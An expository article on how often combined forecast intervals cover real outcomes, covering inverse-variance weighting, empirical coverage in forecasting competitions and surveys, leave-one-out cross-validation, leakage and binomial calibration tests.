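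Medical and ecological researchers use the same weights in meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analyses* (2019) attributes biased averages and under-coverage to the use of estimated within-study variances, especially in small samples. It favours weights based on sample size. A companion study of odds ratios, *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analysis* (2019), advises against the standard inverse-variance intervals because they under-cover.

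Guerre and Wang found a related bias when the true parameter differed between groups. The true values varied around a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the variance of each estimate depended on its group's true value. The inverse-variance average settled near 0.94, and coverage of the true mean fell as they added groups.

### The cost of estimating weights

Simple averages often beat weights that are supposed to be optimal, a finding known as the forecast combination puzzle. In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues attribute this to the standard derivation, which treats the weights as fixed even though they vary with the sample used to estimate them.

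With two forecasts x₁ and x₂, write the estimated weight on x₁ as its average value w plus a fluctuation d. The combined forecast is

wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂ + d(x₁ − x₂)

Standard theory covers only the first two terms, so the claimed variance leaves out the effects of the last one. If d is independent of the forecasts, the last term adds the variance of d times the variance of x₁ − x₂. If the weights and the forecasts come from the same data, d may be correlated with x₁ − x₂. The last term then has a non-zero average, so the combination is biased even though both inputs are unbiased.

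Claeskens and colleagues simulated a million series of 30 observations and combined two forecasts of the next value in each. When the forecasts were about equally good, weights that used the estimated covariance gave an error variance 3–4% higher than equal weights. Weights based on the variances alone gave almost the same error variance as equal weights, because they involve fewer estimates. When one forecast was much better than the other, both kinds of estimated weights gave a lower error variance than equal weights, by up to about 15%.

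A 3–4% increase in variance barely affects coverage, but the increase grows with the number of forecasts. If the weights for m forecasts must sum to 1, there are m − 1 numbers to estimate, and choosing them to minimise past squared errors is a least-squares fit like the one for the sales model. With two forecasts and 30 cases, one number is fitted, which adds about 1/30 to the variance, in line with the simulations. With five forecasts and 20 cases, four numbers are fitted. The variance measured on those cases is then again about 0.8 times the variance under the best fixed weights, the variance on new cases is about 1.2 times it, and a 95% interval covers about 89% of outcomes.

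Allowing for this uncertainty afterwards is difficult. Hounyo and Lahiri (2023), in *Estimating the variance of a combined forecast*, studied the bootstrap, which estimates a variance by repeatedly resampling the data and redoing the calculation. They assumed that each model may leave out variables whose effects are too small to estimate reliably. Resampling whole cases then gives too large a variance, because the omitted effects get mixed in with the noise. Their own method resamples errors from the model with all the variables, and it gives the right variance for weights fixed in advance, such as equal weights. They show that if the weights depend on the data, no method can reliably recover the variance in this setting, however long the record. They also do not account for the bias from the omitted variables, which leaves intervals centred in the wrong place.

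*Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (Qu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) describes the same two obstacles. If all the models are wrong, their average may not approach the truth even with unlimited data, and estimating the weights from the sample makes a valid interval still harder to derive. In the paper's tests, equal weights gave more accurate forecasts than estimated weights for the equity premium (the extra return of shares over safe assets), but estimated weights did better for house prices in Taipei, where larger models predicted more accurately.

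### Bias, tails and the wrong multiple

Averaging can't reduce a bias that all the forecasters share, even if the rest of their errors are independent. Suppose every forecast is too high by 0.3 of its standard deviation. A single 95% interval still covers 94% of outcomes, so the bias is easy to miss. The average of ten forecasts has a claimed standard deviation about a third as large, so the same bias is now almost one standard deviation, and coverage falls to 84%. With 25 forecasts it is 68%, and with 100 it is 15%. If the forecasts also shared noise and the interval allowed for it, coverage would fall more slowly because the interval would stay wider.

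The multiple of 1.96 is also too small when the standard deviation is estimated from only a few cases. The right multiple comes from the t distribution, which resembles the normal but allows for an estimated variance. With 4 degrees of freedom it is 2.78, and using 1.96 gives 88% coverage instead of 95%. *Simulations for estimation of random effects and overall effect in three-level meta-analysis* (2024) reports a similar pattern in simulated meta-analyses. With only five studies and real differences between them, coverage was often below 90% with normal multiples and close to 95% with t multiples.

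Heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, can have little effect on 95% coverage. If errors follow a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and the forecaster knows their variance exactly, a normal 95% interval still covers 95% of outcomes. An 80% interval covers too many, at 86%, and a 99% interval covers about 98%, missing about twice as many as it should. A short record is a greater problem because it may contain none of the rare large errors, which makes the estimated variance too small.

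### Errors that persist, and conditions that change

Forecast errors often persist from one period to the next. In *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, Liu and Vasnev (2026) found a correlation of about 0.54 between successive errors of the combined forecast in Bates and Granger's airline data. The combined forecast was too high in each of the last seven months of 1953. Adding half of the previous month's error to each forecast reduced the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than combining had achieved (from 188 to 150).

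The combination had equal weights, so the persistence came from the input forecasts. Estimated weights can also make the combined errors persist. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the weights don't sum to 1, the combined error contains a fraction of the outcome. Sales that stay high for months then produce errors that persist for months, even if none of the input errors do.

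If forecast errors persist, with each month's error carrying over 0.54 of the previous month's, a variance calculated from twelve months of errors around their own mean is about 17% too small on average, because the mean absorbs part of the persistent error. Treating the monthly errors as independent also makes the standard deviation of the error in the year's total too small by a factor of 1.7, so a 95% interval for that total covers only about 75% of outcomes. Persistence also makes misses cluster. Even if an interval has the right width on average, it covers only about 85% of outcomes in the month after an error of two standard deviations.

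Liu and Vasnev found that a correction of about half the last error often worked well for the US Survey of Professional Forecasters too, but the benefit largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead, because the last known error is then too old to help much.

All of these calculations assume that future errors will resemble past ones. If the variance of the bakery's errors doubles after a competitor opens across the street, a 95% interval based on the old variance covers 83% of Saturdays until the owner's records include enough of the new errors. Average coverage can be close to 95% even when coverage in some periods is lower. Suppose the error variance is 0.5 in calm periods and 1.5 in turbulent ones, and each makes up half the time. A 95% interval based on the average variance of 1 covers 94% of all outcomes, but more than 99% in calm periods and 89% in turbulent ones.

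## How far short do combined intervals fall in practice, and when do they not?

In theory, inverse-variance intervals miss far more outcomes than they should, but hardly anyone seems to have checked this by counting how many real outcomes they contain. Most researchers who have measured the coverage of combined intervals built them by some other rule, and the rule largely determines whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide.

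Three other rules are common. Averaging the interval ends uses the mean of the forecasts' lower ends and the mean of their upper ends, so the combined interval's width is the average of the input widths. An envelope runs from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end, so it is at least as wide as the widest input. A linear pool averages the forecasts' probability distributions and takes an interval from the result. When the forecasts disagree, this interval is usually wider than the one from averaging the ends. Of the four rules, only inverse-variance weighting always gives an interval narrower than every input.

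### Near-tests of the formula

Taylor and Bunn (1999) came close to testing the formula in *Investigating improvements in the accuracy of prediction intervals for combinations of forecasts*. They simulated data from five processes and combined forecasts by regression, by weights that minimise the variance of the combined error, and by simple averaging. They then predicted the spread of the combined errors from a theoretical variance, from the errors on the fitting data, and by a new method that applied quantile regression to those errors. Quantile regression can estimate, for example, the value that 90% of errors fall below, here as a function of how far ahead the forecast is. The new method did best for the simple average, which is the most popular way of combining, and also when the errors did not follow a normal distribution. These results rank the methods on simulated data, but they don't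 show how often a theoretical interval would miss in practice.

Deisenroth and Ng tested products of experts on real flight delays, but they scored the probability each forecast gave to the outcome and did not measure interval coverage.

COVID-19 forecasts can be used to test the independence assumption alone. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) "ensemble", which combined several models' forecasts of US case numbers one week ahead. The ensemble's mean absolute error was 34% below a baseline's, hardly better than the best single model's 33%. According to the paper, combining unbiased models with uncorrelated errors would have cut the baseline's error by 97%.

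That 97% looks too high. The typical size of an average of N independent errors shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so getting from 33% to 97% would take about 500 models as good as the best one. The figure makes more sense as a reduction in variance, which would correspond to a fall of about 83% in the typical error. The ensemble's actual error was nearly four times as large as that fall would have left. If its errors were normal and centred on zero, a 95% interval based on independence would have covered about 40% of outcomes. This is only a rough guide to how the inverse-variance formula would perform, because the ensemble did not use it and the paper attributes part of the gap to bias in the models.

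### Envelopes

The best-known figures that seem to favour combined intervals come from Peter Ellis's blog, freerangestats.info. Ellis took the 3,003 series of the M3 competition, a forecasting contest from 2000, and fitted two automatic methods to each. Exponential smoothing gives recent observations more weight than old ones, and ARIMA predicts each value from earlier values and earlier errors. He averaged the two methods' forecasts into a "hybrid" and counted how many later values fell inside each interval.

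| Method | Coverage of 80% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 75% | 90% |
| ARIMA | 74% | 88% |
| Hybrid | 83% | 94% |

The hybrid's interval is an envelope, which takes the outer edges of the two input intervals. It contains every outcome that either input contains, so it had to cover at least as many as the better of the two. The table therefore shows that two slightly narrow intervals become about right when combined this way, but it is not evidence for any rule that narrows the interval.

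Ellis chose the envelope because he expected the input intervals to be too narrow. Standard intervals are computed as if the chosen model were correct, so they leave out the uncertainty in choosing it. He also tried input intervals simulated with resampled residuals. These covered slightly less (70–72% and 86–88%), and the envelope's coverage fell to 80% and 92%.

Coverage varied widely between series, and for a few, none of the later values fell inside the interval. Ellis (2016), in *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts*, extended the test to the 1,001 series of the first M competition and 1,311 series of tourism data. For non-seasonal series, the envelope was still too narrow at both the 80% and 95% levels in all three collections. For seasonal series, the 80% envelope was too wide in the M3 and tourism data, while the 95% envelope was about right. The hybrid's 83% coverage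 on the M3 data is therefore an average over some intervals that were too narrow and others that were too wide.

Combining only two similar methods is also an easy test for an envelope, because each extra forecast can widen it but never narrow it. Ellis quotes a critic who says one bad model can ruin the interval, and he shows a combination of five methods whose interval is clearly too wide. In the five-forecast example, the formula's 80% interval covers only 54% of outcomes, while an envelope of the five 80% intervals would cover about 99%.

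### Averages of interval ends

The largest set of coverage figures comes from *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations*, by Wang, Yanfei Kang and Feng Li. They took 103,826 series from the M, M3 and M4 competitions. For each series, they started with a set of exponential-smoothing models, removed those with unreasonable intervals, and took a simple average of the rest. The combined intervals covered 87.7% of outcomes on the M data, 92.8% on M3 and 93.3% on M4. The nominal level was presumably 95%, as in the M4 competition, so coverage fell short by about 2 to 7 percentage points.

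Wang also tested rules for trimming, or dropping some models before averaging. Keeping only the more accurate models lowered coverage on all three data sets, to 85.2%, 90.5% and 91.8%. On M4, however, it improved the interval score (an interval's width plus a penalty for outcomes outside it, so lower is better) from 24.7 to 14.3, because some of the untrimmed intervals were so wide that the extra width outweighed the gain in coverage. On the older M and M3 data, trimming worsened the score as well as the coverage.

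The M4 competition of 2018 was the first in its series to judge intervals as well as point forecasts. *The M4 Competition* (2018) says the two most accurate entries had "amazing success" in specifying 95% intervals correctly. The winner was a hybrid of statistical and machine-learning methods. The runner-up combined seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, with weights from an algorithm trained to minimise forecasting error. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*, the organisers knew of no earlier methods that had specified 95% intervals without considerably underestimating the uncertainty. Combining alone can't explain the success, since 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations and the organisers praised the intervals of only the top two.

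The effect of averaging is easier to see when the coverage of the individual intervals is known. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, forecast 1,000 monthly M4 series over the competition's 18-month test period, using exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta (a simple method that won the M3 competition). They averaged the three forecasts decile by decile, so each end of the combined 80% interval is the average of the three methods' corresponding ends.

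| Method | Coverage of 80% intervals | Mean scaled error |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 77.9% | 0.939 |
| Exponential smoothing | 78.4% | 0.966 |
| Theta | 72.3% | 1.006 |
| Average of the three | 78.9% | 0.929 |

The average covers slightly more outcomes than its best member. Its width is the mean of the three widths, but its centre is a little more accurate, so the same width covers more outcomes. When Ebrahim and colleagues also included two earlier forecasting dates for each series, the average covered 80.1% of outcomes.

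Averaging the ends of intervals can also make the combined interval too wide. *CALQA* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which averages of M4 intervals were mostly too wide, and other work in which averaged quantiles were overconfident. The findings are compatible. If every input is calibrated, averaging keeps the inputs' average width but reduces the forecast error, so the combined interval covers too many outcomes. If the inputs are too narrow, the gain in accuracy may not be enough to correct the coverage, which is probably what happened with Wang's exponential-smoothing models.

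COVID-19 death forecasts for the US fall into the second group. Between May 2020 and May 2021, forecasting teams submitted 95% intervals for weekly deaths in each state to a shared hub, which eventually held forecasts from more than fifty models. Over the last 39 weeks of this period, combined intervals were generally too narrow, whether they used the mean or the median of the interval ends. The most accurate rule overall weighted each model by the inverse of its past interval score. This resembles inverse-variance weighting, but it averages the interval ends without then shrinking the width, and its coverage was relatively good. Envelopes also came fairly close to 95% coverage, but they were so wide that they had the worst interval scores. Coverage can look good for very wide intervals because even intervals that always contain the outcome are only 5 percentage points above the target.

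### One survey, three combinations

In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, participants give point forecasts of growth and inflation as well as probabilities for ranges of each. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, combined these probabilities in several ways and checked the 80% intervals against 320 forecasts for each variable, covering 1981 to 2022.

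| Combination rule | Growth: coverage | Growth: average width | Inflation: coverage | Inflation: average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 85.9% | 2.97 points | 85.9% | 2.25 points |
| Mean of interval ends | 79.4% | 2.35 points | 81.9% | 1.88 points |
| Median of interval ends | 77.5% | 2.15 points | 80.0% | 1.68 points |

The linear pool covered too many outcomes, and both rules based on interval endpoints gave shorter intervals that covered fewer. All three had similar interval scores for each variable, so the shorter width roughly offset the lower coverage. The choice between them therefore matters less than it appears from coverage alone.

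The 320 forecasts cover only 42 calendar years, with forecasts from up to eight different dates for each year, so they contain less information than 320 independent cases would. If the cases were independent, the standard error of 80% coverage would be 2.2 percentage points. If all the forecasts for a year hit or missed together, it would be 6.2. The actual standard error is somewhere between, so the linear pool's excess of 6 points could be chance, and so could the small shortfalls of the others. The ranking of the three rules is more reliable because all three were tested on the same outcomes.

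Krüger and Plett also built intervals without using the survey's probabilities. They used three methods to model the errors of past point forecasts as a function of the time left until the end of the target year, then averaged the three methods' interval ends. To test a given year, they fitted the models to all the other years. The averaged intervals covered 76.9% of growth outcomes and 78.4% of inflation outcomes. Their interval scores were clearly better than those of the survey combinations (4.07 compared with about 4.5 for growth, and 2.66 compared with about 3.3 for inflation). For inflation, the linear pool's intervals were about 75% wider than the ones based on past errors.

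They repeated this for 1,307 forecasts of German economic growth from ten institutions, where the averaged intervals covered 81.5% of outcomes. These intervals are for the error of a single institution picked at random, since on most days at most one published a forecast. The result therefore shows that past errors can give about the right width for one forecast, but not whether they do so for a combination of the institutions' forecasts.

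### When a good average hides bad intervals

A combination can reach its nominal level on average and still be badly calibrated in most situations. Ebrahim and colleagues found this in a simulation that compared classical methods with TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google released in August 2026. It was pre-trained on a huge collection of series and forecasts new ones without any fitting. The simulation had 7,200 series from nine processes, including a seasonal pattern, a sudden jump in level and demand that is zero in most periods. Each series had 24, 48, 96 or 200 observations, and the methods forecast the next 12. The classical combination was again the decile-by-decile average of exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta.

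Averaged over the nine processes, the classical methods' 80% intervals covered too few outcomes with 24 observations, and reached or exceeded 80% coverage with 96 or more. But coverage was much further from 80% for individual pairs of process and length. The average distance from 80%, in either direction, was 4.7 percentage points for TimesFM-3, 6.6 for ARIMA, 8.9 for the combination, 10.1 for exponential smoothing and 12.7 for Theta. The combination's distance was only slightly smaller than its three members' average, and larger than ARIMA's. After a sudden jump in level, every classical method covered at least 96.6% of outcomes, because the jump inflated the estimated variance and made the intervals very wide. In the averages over processes, this excess coverage cancelled shortfalls elsewhere. TimesFM-3's coverage also varied with process and length, but less, from 58% to 92%.

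The simulated processes are cleaner than real data and were chosen to differ from one another, so real series may vary less. But Ellis's split between seasonal and non-seasonal series supports the same conclusion.

Coverage can also look right for single outcomes and be far too low for groups of them. Liu and colleagues averaged the interval ends of several forecasts of hourly electricity prices. The 80% intervals covered 81–82% of hours, but only 30–33% of days had all 24 prices inside their intervals. This is partly because 24 prices give more chances for a miss than one. If misses were independent, fewer than 1% of days would have all 24 prices inside, so the misses must cluster on certain days. The intervals would be unreliable for an electricity trader who needs the whole day's prices to stay within range, but they might suit one who deals in single hours, except on days when misses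 cluster.

### What the formula would have covered

None of these researchers calculated the inverse-variance interval for their data, but two of the tests give enough information to estimate its coverage.

Ellis's slides compare point forecasts for the 756 quarterly series in the M3 data. Averaging exponential smoothing and ARIMA gave an error about 4% smaller than either method's. If the two methods' errors had been independent and equal in size, averaging would have reduced the error by 29%, so their correlation was about 0.85. The formula would have made the interval about 29% narrower than its inputs, although the error shrank by only 4%. For the M4 series, the formula's interval for three forecasts can be no more than 58% as wide as the average of the three intervals, whose coverage is known. Both estimates assume normal errors, and the first applies the quarterly correlation to all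 the M3 series.

| Data and nominal level | Coverage of the input intervals | Rule used and its measured coverage | Estimated coverage of the inverse-variance interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3, two methods, 80% | 74–75% | Envelope, 83% | about 60% |
| M3, two methods, 95% | 88–90% | Envelope, 94% | about 76% |
| M4 monthly, three methods, 80% | 72–78% | Averaged ends, 79% | about 53% |

The measured shortfalls are mostly small because the tested rules narrow the interval little or not at all. Averaging the endpoints gives about the same coverage as the inputs or a little more. Since most input intervals are too narrow, most averaged intervals are too, and their coverage usually falls short by a few percentage points. Envelopes and linear pools tend to cover too much unless the inputs are very poor. How well a rule does therefore depends on the forecasts it combines. *Combining Interval Forecasts*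 likewise reports that the ranking of simple rules for professionals' intervals varies with how overconfident the forecasters are and how dependent they are on one another.

Shortfalls of about 20 points or more appear only in the last column. Those figures are estimates, and a direct count of real outcomes could move them by several points but is unlikely to close the gap. For the gap to close, the formula's error in the width would have to be much smaller than the similarity of the two methods' errors implies.

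## How do you check coverage by leaving one case out?

A forecaster who knows the outcomes of past cases can count how many of them fall inside the combined intervals. But the forecaster has usually used the same outcomes to estimate the weights and variances, which makes the count too high. A forecaster with a long record can set some cases aside for testing, but with only 20 cases, testing on ten leaves just ten for estimation. Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) tests each of the 20 cases using estimates from the other 19.

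### The procedure

1. Remove one case from the record.
2. On the remaining cases, refit everything that depends on outcomes: the component forecasts, any bias corrections, the error variances, the error correlations, the weights, and any factor that widens the interval.
3. With these new estimates, form the combined forecast and its interval for the removed case.
4. Record a hit if the interval contains the outcome, and a miss if it doesn't.
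5. Put the case back, remove the next one, and continue until every case has had its turn.
6. Divide the number of hits by the number of cases. This is the LOO estimate of coverage.

A single forecast shows why the case being checked has to be left out. Suppose the bakery's record holds 20 Saturdays with a mean of 20 trays and a standard deviation of 2, and the owner sold 24 trays on one of them. The 95% predictive interval from all 20 Saturdays runs from 15.98 to 24.02, so that Saturday is just a hit. The other 19 have a mean of 19.8 and a standard deviation of 1.81, and their interval runs from 16.1 to 23.4, so the same Saturday is a miss. Including it had moved the centre of the interval towards 24 and widened the interval.

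K-fold cross-validation divides the record into K groups and predicts each group from the others. LOO is the extreme case, with one case in each group. With 20 cases and five groups, each fit would use only 16 cases, compared with 19 under LOO. The estimated weights would be noisier than the ones the forecaster will use, so coverage would look worse than it is. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to test designs, says that LOO has little of this mismatch but that its results can be unstable. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) finds that, under conventional conditions on how a method learns, LOO generally has the lowest variance of any K-fold design, contrary to the common belief that it is the high-variance choice.

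Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, proved a bound on the error of the LOO count itself. Write C for the true coverage of intervals built from all n cases, and Ĉ for the LOO estimate. Then

average of (C − Ĉ)² ≤ 2δ′ + 4δ″(n − 1)/n + 2θ/n

Here δ′ is the probability that dropping one case from the fit changes whether the interval contains a new outcome, δ″ is the same probability for dropping one more case, and θ is the average of coverage × (1 − coverage). The bound holds for any distribution of errors, even heavy-tailed ones, but it requires independent cases from one distribution and a method that ignores their order.

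If dropping a case changes almost nothing, only the last term matters. For coverage near 80%, the typical error of the LOO estimate is then at most about 13 percentage points with 20 cases and 6 with 100. If dropping a case changed whether the interval covers a new outcome even 1% of the time, the bound for 100 cases would be 25 points, too loose to be useful.

### What leaks when a step stays outside the loop

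Leakage occurs when information about a held-out outcome reaches the forecast being tested. This happens whenever the forecaster does one of the steps once on all the cases, instead of repeating it without each held-out case.

Recalculating the variance without the left-out case is the easiest step to forget. Suppose the owner has five past errors of a combined forecast and calculates one standard deviation from all five. A large error then widens the interval it is tested against. With normal errors that average zero, a 95% interval would contain about 98% of the five outcomes on average. If the owner instead calculated the variance from the other four errors each time, the average would be 88%, which is also the coverage that four past errors give for a new case. With only three errors and one shared variance, every outcome would fall inside its interval.

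Fitting the weights to the cases used to check coverage leaks information in the same way. If the owner uses least squares to fit weights for five forecasts to 20 cases, the 95% intervals contain about 95% of those 20 outcomes but fewer than 90% of new ones.

*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) gives an example of leakage. Koyun trained a simulator on thousands of registered clinical trials to predict how much better or worse patients do on a treatment than in the comparison group. A separate error model estimated how far each prediction would miss, so that harder trials could get wider intervals. In one version, Koyun fitted the error model to the simulator's residuals on its own training trials. Those residuals were squeezed towards zero, so the error model returned its lowest possible value for about three quarters of the comparisons tested and could no longer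 distinguish hard trials from easy ones.

This made the error model useless for one purpose. Koyun wanted the simulator to give predictions only where its average error would stay below 0.10 (on a scale where 1 is the difference between no patients and all patients responding). With the collapsed error model, no cut-off met that target on the data used to choose the cut-off, so the simulator gave no predictions. Koyun then refitted the error model to residuals from five-fold cross-validation, keeping each trial's comparisons together. The simulator then gave predictions for 76% of comparisons, with an average error of 0.106.

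Coverage was affected much less, at 84.5% with the collapsed model and 86.7% with the repaired one, against a nominal 90%. Koyun set the overall width using a separate half of the training data, which offset most of the effect. An inverse-variance interval has no such second stage, so residual variances that are too small directly make it too narrow.

An earlier version of Koyun's paper had a different leak. It chose the cut-off for answering on the same comparisons it then used for testing, so it was guaranteed to meet its error target of 0.10. When Koyun chose the cut-off on other data, the average error was 0.106 for trials from the same period and 0.113 for later ones. The same mistake can happen with widening factors. If an owner widens the intervals until they contain 16 of 20 outcomes, then measures coverage on those same 20, the result will be 80% whatever the true coverage is.

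How much a leak matters depends on the step and on the size of the record. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran 29 kinds of experiment on up to 2,047 datasets and measured the effects on the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Rescaling the inputs or calibrating the outputs on all the data, including the test cases, raised the AUC by no more than 0.005. Picking the best of several models by their test results and reporting its score raised the AUC by 0.040 on average, with an increase in 92% of datasets.

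Estimating variances outside the loop can still be unsafe for a forecaster with 20 cases. The median dataset in Roth's collection had about 1,900 cases, and Roth puts the bias from this kind of leak at roughly the number of fitted parameters divided by the number of cases. With four weights and 20 cases, that ratio is one fifth. Roth's result on choosing applies more strongly to small records, because picking the luckiest result gives a larger advantage when there are fewer cases. A forecaster who tries six ways of combining forecasts and reports the LOO coverage of whichever came closest to 80% has let the held-out outcomes influence the choice of method.

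To prevent this, after removing each case, the forecaster runs a second LOO on the other 19, uses it to choose the method, and only then predicts the removed case. Statisticians call this nested cross-validation. Inverse-variance weights also need it when the forecaster fits the component models, because variances estimated from residuals on the fitting data give too much weight to models with many parameters. The inner loop provides held-out errors for estimating the variances. With 20 cases and five component models, the inner loops take 20 × 19 × 5 = 1,900 fits and the predictions take another 100, which a laptop can handle unless the models are very large.

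### Forecasts supplied from outside

Often the forecaster only combines forecasts that other people publish, as with the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The forecaster can't refit the participants' methods but doesn't need to, because the participants gave their forecasts before the outcomes were known. Each time a case is left out, the forecaster still has to redo their own steps without that case: bias corrections, error variances, correlations, weights, any widening factor, and the choice of forecasts.

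If the suppliers also state their variances, and the forecaster uses them unchanged in the inverse-variance formula, no step uses past outcomes. The forecaster then has nothing to refit and can check coverage by counting how many outcomes fall inside the intervals. Koyun did this for three language models that gave their own 90% intervals for the trial results. Claude Sonnet 5's intervals covered 70% of outcomes, and those of two smaller models covered between 58% and 63%.

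This works only if the supplier made its forecasts without access to the outcome. Leaving a case out of the combination doesn't remove the effect of an outcome already used to make one of the forecasts. A company that sells "historical forecasts" may have produced them last month with a model fitted to the whole history. Language models raise the same problem because their training data may contain the outcome. In Koyun's main test, none of the 878 comparisons came from a trial that had finished and reported after Sonnet 5's training data ended, so Koyun couldn't check whether that model had memorized results. For Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, 217 comparisons met the condition.

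### A shortcut for regressions

For models fitted by least squares, one fit gives all the LOO errors. The fitted value for case i is a weighted sum of all the outcomes, and the weight on the case's own outcome is its leverage, hᵢ. The LOO error is

(residual of case i) / (1 − hᵢ)

To see why, let pᵢ be the prediction for case i from a fit without it. Now put the case back, but with pᵢ in place of its real outcome yᵢ. The new point lies exactly on the fitted line, so it adds nothing to the sum of squares and the line doesn't move. The fit to all n cases therefore returns pᵢ at this point. With the real outcome, it returns the ordinary fitted value fᵢ. The two fits differ only in one outcome, whose weight is hᵢ, so

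fᵢ − pᵢ = hᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ)

Subtracting both sides from yᵢ − pᵢ leaves yᵢ − fᵢ = (1 − hᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ), which gives the formula.

When the model is just an average of n cases, every leverage is 1/n. The Saturday with 24 trays had a residual of 4, so its LOO error is 4/0.95 = 4.21, which is also 24 minus the other Saturdays' mean of 19.79. In general, the leverages add up to the number of fitted parameters. With five parameters and 20 cases, the average leverage is 0.25, so LOO errors are typically a third larger than residuals.

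The interval also needs a variance that excludes the case. If S is the sum of squared residuals and p the number of parameters, that variance is

(S − residual² / (1 − hᵢ)) / (n − p − 1)

This scheme also works for combination weights that must sum to 1. With five forecasts, the forecaster subtracts the fifth from the outcome and from each of the other four, then regresses the outcome difference on the four forecast differences without a constant. For plain inverse-variance weights, the update is simpler. The forecaster subtracts the omitted case's squared error from each forecast's total and divides by n − 1. None of these shortcuts is enough when the component models and the weights are fitted to the same cases, because removing a case changes the component errors on all the others. The forecaster then has to refit.

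Gaussian processes have similar formulas for the LOO means and variances under given settings of the process. *Robust Prediction Interval estimation for Gaussian Processes by Cross-Validation method* (Acharki, Bertoncello and Garnier, 2021) uses them to adjust the settings until LOO coverage reaches the nominal level. Testing the adjusted intervals requires other cases, because the LOO cases helped set their width.

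Removing the busy Saturday left a mean of 19.8, slightly below 20, and removing a quiet one would have left a mean slightly above 20. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) shows that this effect produces a perfect negative correlation between the held-out outcomes and the means of the remaining cases. A forecaster who judged a simple average by how well its LOO forecasts correlate with outcomes would get −1, which would make the average look worse than useless. Hit counts don't have this problem, because the variance of the LOO error is σ²(1 + 1/19), the same as for a new Saturday predicted from 19 records.

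### Reading the count

LOO gives a count such as 14 hits out of 20, and the forecaster has to decide whether that is due to chance or poor intervals. If each interval has an 80% chance of containing its outcome and the hits are independent, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a biased coin. The basic test in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) uses this distribution to calculate the probability of a count at least as low as the observed one if coverage equalled the nominal level.

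If 80% intervals have their stated coverage, the probability of 12 or fewer hits in 20 cases is about 3%, so 12 hits are fairly strong evidence of under-coverage. Thirteen hits are much weaker evidence, because the probability of 13 or fewer is 9%. For 95% intervals, the probability of 17 or fewer hits in 20 cases is about 8%, so an observed coverage of 85% is not enough to reject a nominal 95%.

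| Cases | 80% intervals: count with probability below 5% | 95% intervals: count with probability below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 or fewer (3.2%) | 16 or fewer (1.6%) |
| 50 | 34 or fewer (3.1%) | 44 or fewer (3.8%) |
| 100 | 72 or fewer (3.4%) | 90 or fewer (2.8%) |

Twenty cases are usually enough to catch the worst failures. In the five-forecast example, the formula's 80% intervals cover 54% of outcomes, and 20 cases would include 12 hits or fewer about 78% of the time. The 95% intervals cover 74% of outcomes, and 20 cases would include 16 hits or fewer about 80% of the time.

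Smaller shortfalls take far more data to detect. Suppose a forecaster wants a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and catches a real shortfall 80% of the time. Telling 90% coverage from 95% then takes roughly 150 cases, and telling 75% from 80% takes about 420. Most of the measured shortfalls for averaged intervals were a few percentage points, so a company with three years of monthly forecasts has little chance of detecting one in its own record.

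A passing count is also weak evidence of good coverage. Even if all 20 outcomes fall inside their 95% intervals, true coverage could be as low as 86%, because intervals with 86% coverage would contain all 20 outcomes about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

These one-sided tests reject intervals only for having too few hits. Valentin recommends them where overconfidence is the danger, since a two-sided test also rejects intervals for being too wide. A forecaster who also cares about width should use the two-sided version or, when comparing forecasts, a score that penalises width.

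With enough cases, by contrast, a test will reject any intervals that aren't exactly right. The average of exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta covered 78.9% of about 18,000 monthly outcomes at a nominal 80%. If those outcomes were independent, the shortfall would be nearly four standard errors, and a strict test would reject intervals that most users would accept. Valentin's solution is a tolerance margin, typically 1 to 5 points, which the forecaster fixes in advance. With a margin of 2 points, the test checks whether coverage is below 78%, and these intervals pass.

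A margin also makes it easier for bad intervals to pass a small test. With 20 cases, 80% intervals and a margin of 5 points, 12 hits no longer count as evidence of failure, because intervals with 75% coverage produce 12 or fewer about 10% of the time. Only 11 or fewer hits would count. Passing this test doesn't show that coverage is adequate. A forecaster who must show that should require a number of hits that would be unlikely if coverage were below the lowest acceptable level. For 95% intervals and a minimum acceptable coverage of 90%, that takes at least 29 cases, even with no misses.

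### Checking every level at once

A forecaster can count hits at 50%, 80%, 90% and 95%, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Valentin notes that ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The counts also overlap heavily, since any outcome inside a central 80% interval is also inside the 90% interval.

The probability integral transform (PIT) replaces all these counts with one number per case, the forecast probability of an outcome at or below the one that occurred. Suppose the bakery's forecast is normal with a mean of 20 trays and a standard deviation of 2, and the owner sells 23. The PIT value is the forecast probability of selling 23 trays or fewer, which is 0.933. An 80% interval leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of the distribution, so it covers only outcomes with PIT values between 0.1 and 0.9 and misses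 this one. A 95% interval covers outcomes with PIT values between 0.025 and 0.975, so it includes this one.

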